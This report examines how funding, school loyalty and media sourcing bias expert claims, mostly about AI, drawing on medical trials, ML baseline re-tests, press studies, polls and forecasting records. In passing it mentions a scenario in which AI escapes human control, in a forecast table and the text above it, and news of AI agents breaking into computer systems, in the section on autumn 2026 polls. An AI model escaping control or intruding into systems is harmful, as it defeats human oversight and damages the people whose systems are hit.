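If 60 of every 100 independent studies had results that favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had conclusions that favoured the product, about 80 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to show anything.

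The last row, which matters most for anyone who listens to experts, compares what researchers measured (the results) with what they wrote about it (the conclusions). If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent papers, they would agree in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This gap can't come from companies paying for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, though that might be an honest reason for their better results.

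The usual quality checks did not detect the bias. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is getting which treatment. But a sponsor can influence a study that passes these checks. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways to do so, such as the framing of the question, the choice of analysis, selective reporting and spin.

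The results of the most cited clinical trials usually favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports this for 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Doctors probably cite successful trials more than failed ones, so these percentages would be too high for trials in general.

Industry sponsorship does not always push results in the sponsor's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal research on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, studies without industry money measured larger benefits. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results,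 even if it later wants people to see them in a favourable light. Someone who assumed from the funding alone that industry studies would favour the drugs would have been wrong about the measured benefits but probably right about the papers' conclusions, although with so few papers the difference in conclusions could be chance.

### Choosing the test that suits the theory

Consciousness researchers compete over theories more than products, which makes their field more like AI research. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it across the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly in the back of the brain.

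Yaron and colleagues (2022), in *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, collected 412 experiments whose authors had related their findings to at least one of four leading theories. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% tested predictions from more than one. The team then trained a program to guess, from an experiment's methods alone, which of three theories it would support. (The fourth had too few experiments.)

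The program was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 68% for always giving the most common answer for each theory. Knowing the methods therefore removed about two-fifths of the errors. The most useful clue was whether the researchers had studied a person's overall state, such as being awake or under anaesthetic, or the content of an experience, such as seeing a face. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% were about states, while 73% of those that supported workspace theory were about content.

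Some of this may be a division of labour, since the theories emphasise different aspects of consciousness. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two kinds of experiment separately, the methods only weakly predicted which theory an experiment supported, or did not predict it at all. The researchers could not tell whether the bias was absent or they had too little data to find it. Either way, a reader who saw only one theory's experiments would misjudge how well it had done against its rivals.

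The Cogitate consortium tried to prevent this with an adversarial collaboration, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Before anyone saw the results, supporters of both theories agreed on predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Teams with no stake in either theory then ran the experiments. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

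Each theory passed some tests and failed others. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers did not find the second burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the synchrony was brief. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and printed both sides' interpretations after their own.

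There is little sign that the experiment changed many minds, though nobody seems to have measured this. In a 2023 draft, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*, the consortium mentioned how hard it is to change people's minds. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, published in June 2026, 39% of respondents named workspace theory among the most promising and 26% named integrated information theory. Both theories clearly still have many supporters, but these percentages can't show whether either lost support without an earlier survey of the same people.

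Cogitate made both sides state in advance what would count against them, which ordinary experiments in the field seldom do. The eight-week debate on AI risk also left most of the disagreement in place. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, examined several of the most widely debated findings about consciousness and concluded that all of them had done little to advance the debate between theories.

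### When the older AI method gets a fair chance

Anyone who proposes a new machine learning method has to compare it with an older one, called the baseline. Both have settings that people choose largely by trial and error, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network's weights change at each step of training. If researchers spend weeks tuning their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, the new method may win for that reason alone. DARPA's speech contests reduced this problem because each team tuned its own system.

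Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, and the usual one is AdamW. Inventors of alternatives had claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million weights, as large a gain as most of the inventors had claimed for a new optimizer.

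When researchers tuned AdamW and ten alternative training methods with equal care, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion weights. If a training run costs $100 million, a method that reaches the same performance 1.1 times as fast would save about $9 million, while one that is twice as fast would save $50 million.

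Some of this shrinkage comes from model size rather than favouritism. Some of the new optimizers help small models more than large ones, and their inventors had mostly tested them on small models. A remaining gain of 10% is still worth having, and the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used a variant of one of the new optimizers. Another careful group working at about the same time ranked some of the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how much text each group's models processed between updates.

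The most persistent failures come from recommender systems, programs that suggest products or films. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked at 18 neural network methods from leading conferences and could rerun only seven. Simple methods, such as suggesting what similar customers had chosen, often beat six of them. On one dataset, showing everyone the same list of popular items worked best. The top five items on that list included the right one 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the new neural network. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural ones.

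These failures continued after they were publicized. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) covers 13 recent papers on systems that try to infer what a customer wants to do. The code from five could be made to run, and each of those five systems did worse than at least one older method. *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested four systems that borrow a technique from image generators, and an existing method equalled or beat every one. In the version published in 2026, well-tuned simple methods even beat the scores reported in the original papers.

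Loyalty to a school seems to be part of the cause. The first of these studies observed that researchers sometimes compare a new deep learning method only with other deep learning methods. If those methods never beat a well-tuned simple method, the new one can outperform them all and still be worse than a much older method. Benigni and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias leads researchers to design experiments that favour their own models.

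The people who do the re-testing have interests too. Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach worked on all four of the studies from 2019 and 2025, and finding no progress has become their speciality. They seem to have treated the new methods fairly. When the published code for one system performed much worse than its authors had reported, Shehzad and colleagues used better settings that other researchers had found. One simple method still equalled or beat the system on every measure. But critics naturally pick fields where they expect to find problems, so the 2025 result of nine failures out of nine can't be used to estimate the failure rate across AI research.

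Elsewhere, the size of the error varies widely. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a program that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a reasonable one. It also cites a speedup announced by the AI company Sakana, which fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when the same code was compared more fairly. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), researchers tuned an existing kind of network for simulating physical systems. It beat the published scores for networks of its type on 15 of 17 tasks, sometimes with an error ten to a hundred times smaller. The researchers warn that this doesn't show which design is best, since the other designs had also received little tuning.

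### Which figures apply to public statements about AI?

The re-tests apply most directly when a company announces that its model or method beats a competitor's. If the company ran the comparison itself, it also decided how well to set up the competitor's version, much as the inventors of optimizers did. Listeners have good reason to suspect that a claimed twofold advantage is really smaller, but they can't correct it by a standard factor, because the true advantage might be 1.5 times, 1.1 times or nothing. They have less reason for suspicion when someone else ran the test, and hardly any when the claim is a computer-checked proof, which has no baseline that could be set up badly.

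The medical figures are harder to apply to expert claims about AI. The risk ratio of 1.27 comes from published trials, most of which had a protocol setting out what to measure and how, and reviewers who could ask for changes. An expert in a press interview has neither, and usually gives a conclusion without the results behind it. Since sponsored papers are less reliable in their conclusions even when readers can check the results, the slant in interviews could well be larger. It could also be smaller, because a single interview is seldom worth as much money as a drug trial may be to its sponsor. The ratio is therefore not a suitable correction for an expert's forecast.

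Psychotherapy researchers' allegiance to a therapy is the closest match to loyalty to an AI school, because it covers training and conviction as well as money. But a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results describes many studies together, so it can't identify which ones are biased or show whether LeCun or Bengio is exaggerating. At that level, the researchers' preferred therapy would still do worse in 37 trials out of 100.

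These estimates can't be applied, even roughly, to claims about extinction, because they all depend on outcomes that somebody could compare, such as patients' symptoms or a program's speed. There is no set of past AI catastrophes against which to compare the claims of worried and unworried experts.

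## Which expert claims reach the press, the public and lawmakers?

Most people have to judge forecasts about AI by the experts they hear. Journalists and lawmakers choose those experts in ways that favour some positions over others. Before ChatGPT, American and European newspapers relied heavily on company sources and rarely discussed extinction. Warnings of extinction have since become far more prominent, and some researchers complain that they distract the public from the harm AI already does. Experiments have found no consistent evidence of this in public opinion, but the experiments did not test whether the warnings divert money or lawmakers' time.

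### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), a sociologist who had studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles proposed a curve showing how uncertainty about a technology changes with distance from the people who produce the knowledge. On his curve, the producers are fairly uncertain because they know the weak points, so he called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. Committed users, who rely on the technology without having tested it themselves, are the least uncertain and form the trough. Outsiders and supporters of a rival technology are the most uncertain.

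*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's account of the missile research, notes that Barry Goldwater made the doubtful accuracy of American missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. He wanted the United States to spend more on bombers.

The people who talk about AI can be placed on the same curve:

| Position | Missiles | AI | Expected doubt |
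|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Specialists who estimated accuracy | Researchers who train and test models | Moderate |
| Committed users | Officials whose plans relied on the missiles | Company executives, investors and business customers | Low |
| Rivals and outsiders | Supporters of bombers | Schools with other methods, and critics outside the field | High |

Journalists don't consistently side with one research school. A reporter who relies on a company's executives will probably repeat their certainty, while one who calls a rival school will report its doubts.

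The reading group objected that the curve uses one axis for both distance from the engineers and other reasons for doubt, since Goldwater's doubts came from his politics rather than his distance. The same problem arises in AI with LeCun, who oversaw Meta's language models while promoting an alternative to them.

When Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers, she could not easily separate the producers of models from the users, and she found that producers were sometimes worse than users at seeing their own models' flaws. Researchers at AI companies are also hard to classify, because they now use their own models for much of their work.

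MacKenzie's certainty trough also fits badly with the interviews in which researchers at the leading AI companies saw fewer obstacles ahead than academics did. But the interviews asked for forecasts, while MacKenzie was describing confidence in a technology that already exists. The comparison also depends on what people are certain about. Hinton, for example, is confident that AI will become very capable but doubts that anyone will be able to control it.

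Producers may also hide their doubts in public. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) reports what 25 AI specialists in Britain said about how they promote their work. They complained that hype leads people to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver, but many admitted to exaggerating slightly to get funding. Rosenblatt, too, was more careful in his technical work than in the press. Galanos adds that famous people with no technical speciality in AI shaped the public debate more than the specialists did.

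### Whom do journalists quote?

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018) examined eight months of articles from six British news outlets and found that a third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. Scientists and business both had a strong voice by then, but the articles were mostly about progress and economic effects, and much less about ethics.

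An article's tone is associated with its choice of sources. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers describing their own systems as having one.

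| People quoted | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources did not necessarily cause this difference. A reporter who writes about a new product will usually call its maker, and one who writes about a biased algorithm will call the people it harmed. Journalists also add their own judgement. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised the drawbacks, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 articles, and 56% of those were mainly critical. People who resigned in protest were therefore already familiar in the news before Coxon did so in 2026.

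In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) examined ten German newspapers from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to April 2024. They found scientists and entrepreneurs almost equally represented. But most of the experts knew AI from developing it, often at a company, and few offered an independent assessment of how well it worked. Counting professors and executives separately would not have shown this, because a professor may also develop AI.

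Newspapers can also influence readers by how they use the word "expert". Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it analysed worked in the commercial technology industry. The people the newspaper called experts on what a technology could do were usually industry insiders. It more often presented academics and charity leaders as sceptics, whatever they had claimed. This can make an outsider's evidence about a system's abilities look like hostility.

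Warnings about danger do not guarantee a company more coverage. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which examined 12,000 articles from 2025, reported that OpenAI received 22% of all coverage of AI companies and Anthropic only 4%, although Anthropic had made safety central to its image. This is weak evidence about how warnings affect coverage, because Carma sells media monitoring and OpenAI had a much better-known product.

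### How the press cools a controversy

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, ask why the established press does not usually convey the controversy over AI among researchers. They call the result a "cold controversy".

Vicsek and colleagues found that more than half of the newspaper articles they studied mentioned AI's shortcomings, and that complaints about broken promises were more common than extravagant praise. But a reporter can write that a product disappointed its customers without mentioning that research schools disagree about whether its method can ever work, so readers may never hear of a dispute that would help explain the failure.

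The sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues asked experts which AI controversies mattered, to find out what the press might be missing. At a London workshop in March 2023, participants discussed English-language disputes from the previous ten years. According to Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), these included the use of facial recognition by police and in schools, and structural problems with general-purpose AI, such as its lack of transparency. Poletti, Marres and colleagues later extended the consultation to France, Germany and Canada, and asked for important controversies that people might have overlooked (*A tale of two controversies*, 2026).

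The experts consulted specialize in AI and society, a community whose concerns are close to those of AI ethics. A similar consultation of safety researchers would probably have produced a different list. The results are good evidence of what one group of experts thinks the public should hear more about, but they can't show which of the field's disputes are most important.

### AI ethics against AI safety

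Ethics and safety researchers both think that companies develop AI with too little care, but each group criticises the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the two criticisms in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Ethics researchers make what the paper calls the distraction argument, that concern about unlikely future catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from present harm, much of it to marginalised people. Engineers on the safety side make the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system.

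The safety and ethics communities rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped co-authorship among people with more than one of these papers, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single community.

The 83% figure seems to exclude the 51% of the 4,564 authors on the map who had written about both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own group. These percentages fit the 83% exactly if the calculation leaves out everyone who had worked on both subjects. For every 100 collaborations between pure safety researchers, there would then be about 36 between the communities and 77 within ethics, so 177 of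 213, or 83%, would be within one community. If these specialists had chosen partners at random, the share would have been about 51%. Specialists therefore do collaborate mostly within their own community, but they make up only about half of the regular authors.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from scientific collaboration in general, where a few people have very many co-authors. The map also leaves out citations, so researchers who never write together may read each other's work.

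### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument spread mainly through the press. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from urgent problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics have mostly made their case in opinion pieces, blogs and social media posts, and that few scholars have set it out systematically.

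Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

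The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed the average rating. The earlier results for the two ratings on a five-point scale come from the first study, and the rest come from the second.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier result | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
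| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would be serious | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the last three rows should be negative. Only one of their six results is negative, and it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study, although that study had no British participants and so was not an exact repetition. After the same correction, the only clear effects were the two increases in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

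This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do. People can also rate two dangers highly at once, while a foundation can't give the same money to two projects. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay sympathetic to the safety side, went further and called the whole distraction claim untrue. It also noted that Hoes had called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom", so she evidently wasn't trying to help the safety community.

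The newspaper studies suggest that until late 2022, ethics researchers competed for space mainly with business news, not with warnings about extinction. A quarter of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues analysed mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality, while only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Ethics also received less attention than progress and economics in the coverage that Zai and colleagues studied. Extinction has received much more coverage since late 2022, so these counts can't show whether it has recently displaced other topics.

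Some campaigners have concluded that talk of extinction is not the best way to alarm people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that public concern rises more when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. This gives anyone who wants to mobilise the public a reason to talk about those harms, even if extinction worries them most. The public may then get a poor idea of what the campaigners believe.

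### Letters, testimony and China

Experts also take their disputes directly to governments. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In July 2026 Nvidia and AI company staff competed for Washington's attention, Nvidia with its letter defending open-weight models and the staff with their warning. Lawmakers can find an impressive list of signatures for either more or less regulation, but the length of a list reflects how well its organisers gathered support more than what most researchers think.

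Testimony can change with circumstances. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind because Chinese models had improved greatly, but by then OpenAI also had more to lose from delays, and the new administration was more hostile to regulation.

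AI companies have used competition with China to argue for different policies. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI cited it in arguing for overriding state AI laws and letting companies train models on copyrighted works, while Anthropic cited it in arguing for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. That May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the existing controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Each position suited the company's business. OpenAI needs text to train its models, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips, and Nvidia wants to sell those chips.

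A lawmaker needs to know how much a particular rule would change the two countries' positions, even though the rivalry with China is real and any of these policies might be right. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a new rule delays each release by one month for a safety review. If they can keep training the next model during the review, customers get every model a month late, but the delays do not accumulate. If training has to stop during each review, six reviews could use up the lead. Someone who warns that regulation will let China win should be able to say which case they mean.

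Lobbying also happens in private, where rival experts can't answer it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The company agreed to change its proposal only after other people had read it, which suggests lawmakers should be more cautious about advice that an expert's opponents have not seen.

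### What the polls of autumn 2026 can show

Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and only 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. One of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

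These figures do not show that the public has sided with safety researchers. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because of deepfakes or a threatened job, without having heard of misalignment. The 73% also combines people who are very worried with those who are only somewhat worried, and respondents did not have to choose between extinction and other dangers. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely, but many people could think that and still be worried.

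The polls are even weaker evidence of experts' influence. Coxon's warning and news of AI agents breaking into real computer systems both came in September, and many people had by then used AI at work for years. A poll taken in October can't separate the effects of these causes. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. People in those regions may have heard different experts, but their economies and experience of new technology also differ.

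Measuring experts' influence would require asking people the same question before and after they hear a warning, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who did not hear it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest to this, but they tested only the immediate effect of a few headlines.

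## Have experts' wrong predictions favoured their own approach?

If loyalty to a school distorts judgement, we would expect experts to tend to overrate their own approach or underrate a rival one. Most of the famous mistakes in AI forecasting fit this pattern. But in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, people with no AI school to defend underestimated AI by even more than the specialists did, so people can underestimate AI without being loyal to any school.

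### Famous predictions

The table lists some well-known predictions and their outcomes as of early December 2026. Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik worked at Bell Labs, and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and escapes human control. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

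| Forecaster | School | Prediction | Outcome | Did the error favour their school? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Symbolic AI | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Yes |
| Feigenbaum, 1983 | Symbolic AI | Japan's AI project could make it the dominant industrial power | It did not | Yes |
| Jackel, 1995 | Neural networks | A theory will explain large networks by 2000 | None did | Yes |
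| Vapnik, 1995 | Statistical learning theory | Nobody sensible will use 1995-style networks in 2005 | People still did | Yes |
| Hinton, 2016 | Neural networks | AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Hospitals still train and hire them | Yes |
| LeCun, 2022 | World models | Text alone will never teach a model that an object moves with the table under it | Models learned this | Yes |
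| Marcus, 2022 | Hybrids | Neural networks alone are the wrong tool for reasoning | Disputed | Unclear |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Neural networks | AI might solve a Millennium Prize Problem in a year and a half | OpenAI's AI did, about two months late | Hardly an error |
| *AI 2027* authors, August 2026 | AI safety | AI may well replace human AI researchers by about 2029 | Not yet due | Not yet known |

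All six clear errors favoured the forecaster's own school. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's bold predictions are mostly about the methods they work on or compete with, so they have few chances to err in a rival's favour.

Simon and Newell first presented their forecasts to a meeting of operations researchers. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society to developments only a decade away. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, nearly thirty years after the forecast's deadline. When the theorem forecast came true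 depends on what counts as important. A program settled an old problem in algebra, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996, and the proofs of 2026 certainly qualify.

Garvey thinks these promises helped persuade ARPA to fund AI, although the agency was also worried about the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. Promises can become more exaggerated in this way even if researchers don't become more optimistic.

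Feigenbaum's prediction was a warning, but it also favoured his speciality, because it would frighten only people who believed that expert systems would be enormously valuable. Japan had planned a large national project based loosely on his expert systems, and he praised it at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm about it. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he argued that the project could help make Japan the world's dominant industrial power, and that America needed a large project of its own. According to Garvey, the Japanese had not planned any commercial products.

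The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of symbolic AI, seems not to have said that computers would never play good chess, though AI researchers attributed that flat prediction to him and people often remember him for it. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had been describing existing programs. But his broader argument did make strong computer chess look unlikely, because he thought good players see which moves matter without searching through the alternatives. Deep Blue won largely by searching, at about 200 million positions a second.

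### Two bets at Bell Labs

Jackel and Vapnik wrote down the terms of their disagreement in advance. Jackel directed the group in which LeCun developed neural networks that read handwriting. LeCun said on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that within two months of his arrival in 1988, the networks were beating all earlier results on a collection of handwritten zip codes. By the mid-1990s they were reading cheques commercially. Vapnik had co-invented a rival method, the support vector machine, which separates two kinds of example by the widest possible gap. It had mathematical limits on how often it should make mistakes on new examples, and neural networks had nothing comparable.

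On 14 March 1995 the two men bet a fancy dinner on each of two questions, with LeCun as a witness:

- Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks work as well as they do on large databases. This meant clear conditions and bounds.
- Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

Each lost the bet he had proposed. Nobody had produced the bounds by 2000, and people were still using similar networks in 2005. But Vapnik had judged the field's direction well, since most machine learning researchers had by then moved to other methods, including his own. His bet looks more foolish now than it was because deep learning later succeeded.

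KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that Vapnik, despite losing his bet, was still challenging the ad hoc approach of deep learning three years after it won the ImageNet contest. He could point to the bet that Jackel had lost, because nobody had yet explained satisfactorily why the networks worked. Vapnik's school cared more about that kind of understanding, while Jackel's cared more about whether the networks were useful.

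### Hinton, LeCun and Marcus

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The explanation is reasonable, since radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, but a medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have given up a secure career.

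Hinton, the best-known advocate of neural networks, has also underestimated his own approach. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had until recently thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Loyalty to neural networks can't explain that estimate, because it would have led him to expect faster progress.

LeCun's forecasts fit the loyalty explanation better. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that everybody knows an object on a table will move if someone pushes the table, but that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. Also in 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that betting against deep learning had never been a good idea. He was right about deep learning, which he had helped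 to invent, but wrong about language models, a branch of it that competed with his newer approach.

Dina reported that in July 2026 LeCun repeated his broader claim that language models will not lead to real intelligence. That claim is too vague to score as right or wrong.

In a 2022 reply to LeCun and Browning in Noema, Marcus wrote that deep learning remained "massively unreliable" at language and reasoning. He cited Google's Minerva, which scored 50% on a hard school mathematics exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He said deep learning was the wrong tool for certain jobs when used on its own, but denied that he expected its progress to stop.

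Marcus's claim was a fair description of Minerva, but it is hard to judge as a forecast. Today's mathematical systems often combine neural networks with calculators and proof checkers, so both Marcus and the believers in scale can take credit for them. Anyone who took him to mean that systems like Minerva would stay bad at mathematics was badly misled.

Claims by Marcus's opponents were also hard to test. Marcus quotes Hinton as saying in November 2020 that deep learning would be able to do "everything", a prediction that has no deadline and so can never be proved wrong. He also points out that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wanted to replace symbol manipulation in 2015, while LeCun and Browning later wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed it was necessary. Marcus called this a retreat, though LeCun could say he was only clarifying his position.

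### Scored forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these arguments by asking for probabilities. Many use the Brier score, which also appeared in the research on emergent abilities. For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the event happens:

- a forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04;
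- a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Forecasters graded by the Brier score, where lower is better, do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 10% to please sceptical colleagues raises the expected score to 0.25, and so does saying 50% to please enthusiastic ones. Experts face no such penalty for exaggerating in an interview.

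In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results, which were three scores on standard tests and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

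| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters had no careers in AI to protect, but they tended to expect slow change. Critics of language models may have made similar errors for the same reason, so a low forecast from someone like LeCun does not by itself show loyalty to world models. The four questions are not independent evidence, however, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them.

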